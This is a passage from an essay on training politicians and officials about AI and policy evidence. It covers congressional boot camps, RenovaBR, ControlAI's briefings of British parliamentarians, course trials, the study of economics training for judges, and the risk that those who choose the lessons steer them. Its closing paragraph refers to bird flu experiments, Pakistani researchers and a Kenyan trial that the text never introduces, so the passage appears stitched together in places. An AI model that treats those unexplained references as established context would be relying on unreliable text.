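Some politicians study AI on their own initiative. Don Beyer, a US congressman, began taking university classes in his seventies towards a master's degree in machine learning. Few legislators have the time, so much of the formal teaching goes to their staff. Stanford University, for example, runs an AI boot camp for congressional aides. An aide may influence a bill but not be present when party leaders settle the vote.

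The Apolitical Foundation, which wants to modernise political leadership, said in January 2025 that politicians lacked technical fluency. A report by its sister company had put the share of public servants with AI training at 15%, and the foundation guessed that the figure for politicians was the same or lower. It also published a list of ten qualities and habits for leaders in an age of AI, including empathy, curiosity and charisma. Contributors suggested them for discussion at a conference, and the list gives no evidence that they can be taught.

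Other groups train people before they win office. RenovaBR, a Brazilian school for future politicians, selected its first class from thousands of applicants, and 17 members of that class won seats in 2018. Their success may partly reflect the school's selection of promising people rather than its training, and winning an election doesn't show that someone will govern well.

Campaigners also brief legislators directly. ControlAI, a group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, wrote in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. By December more than 100 had publicly backed its campaign. Public backing can be counted and comes from people with some power, but those who agreed to a meeting may already have been worried. Signing a statement shows that they agree with the campaign, but it doesn't show that their judgment about AI has improved.

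Better tests of training are possible. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026) reports a trial of an online course in behavioural economics for Latin American and Caribbean officials, who took a seven-question test either before or after the course. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. They had clearly learned something, but the trial did not measure the course's effect on policy. The British Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) describes a trial in which some civil servants started a course on evaluation while others waited. A parliament could do the same with new members, since all of them would eventually get the training, and compare the questions that trained and waiting members asked ministers.

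### Who chooses the lessons

The clearest case of training that changed powerful people's decisions is also a warning, because whether it improved those decisions depends largely on one's politics. From 1976 an American centre for law and economics taught economics to federal judges, with money from companies and conservative foundations. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu found that judges who attended later ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave longer prison sentences. According to Mehmood and colleagues, that research attributes up to 30% of a recent shift towards economic conservatism among American judges to such training. The judges chose to attend, however, so some may have been changing their views already.

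Dror wants bodies such as the World Academy of Art and Science and the Club of Rome to take a leading part in priming politicians. These unelected bodies would help to decide which qualities count as good. Dror combines an account of the dangers with strong views on what to do about them, including support for global surveillance and a ban on any human enhancement research that might affect the future of the species. A politician could accept Dror's warning and reject both remedies, but only if the teacher made clear that the warning and the remedies were separate.

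In *Guiding civil servants to improve institutional decision-making*, organisers from the effective altruism movement say they are looking into adding a version of their project to the Dutch civil service traineeship, which would make some of the movement's ideas compulsory training for new officials. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021) warns that many interested parties may overload local leaders with selective evidence.

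Suspicion of such influence can also damage a politician. In 2019 Tabata Amaral, a Brazilian congresswoman who had studied at RenovaBR, voted for a pension reform that her party opposed. Ciro Gomes, a leading figure in the party, accused politicians like her of belonging to a "clandestine party". She may have voted for the reform because she thought it was right, but voters could not easily tell whether she had.

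Legislatures can reduce the risk by choosing several teachers who disagree. Before a vote on the bird flu experiments, members could hear from a virologist who wants to do them and another who wants to ban them, and learn who funds each virologist's institution. They could also publish the course materials in advance. If the researchers in Pakistan had done that with their summary, somebody who knew the Kenyan trial could have corrected the claim about schooling before the officials read it.
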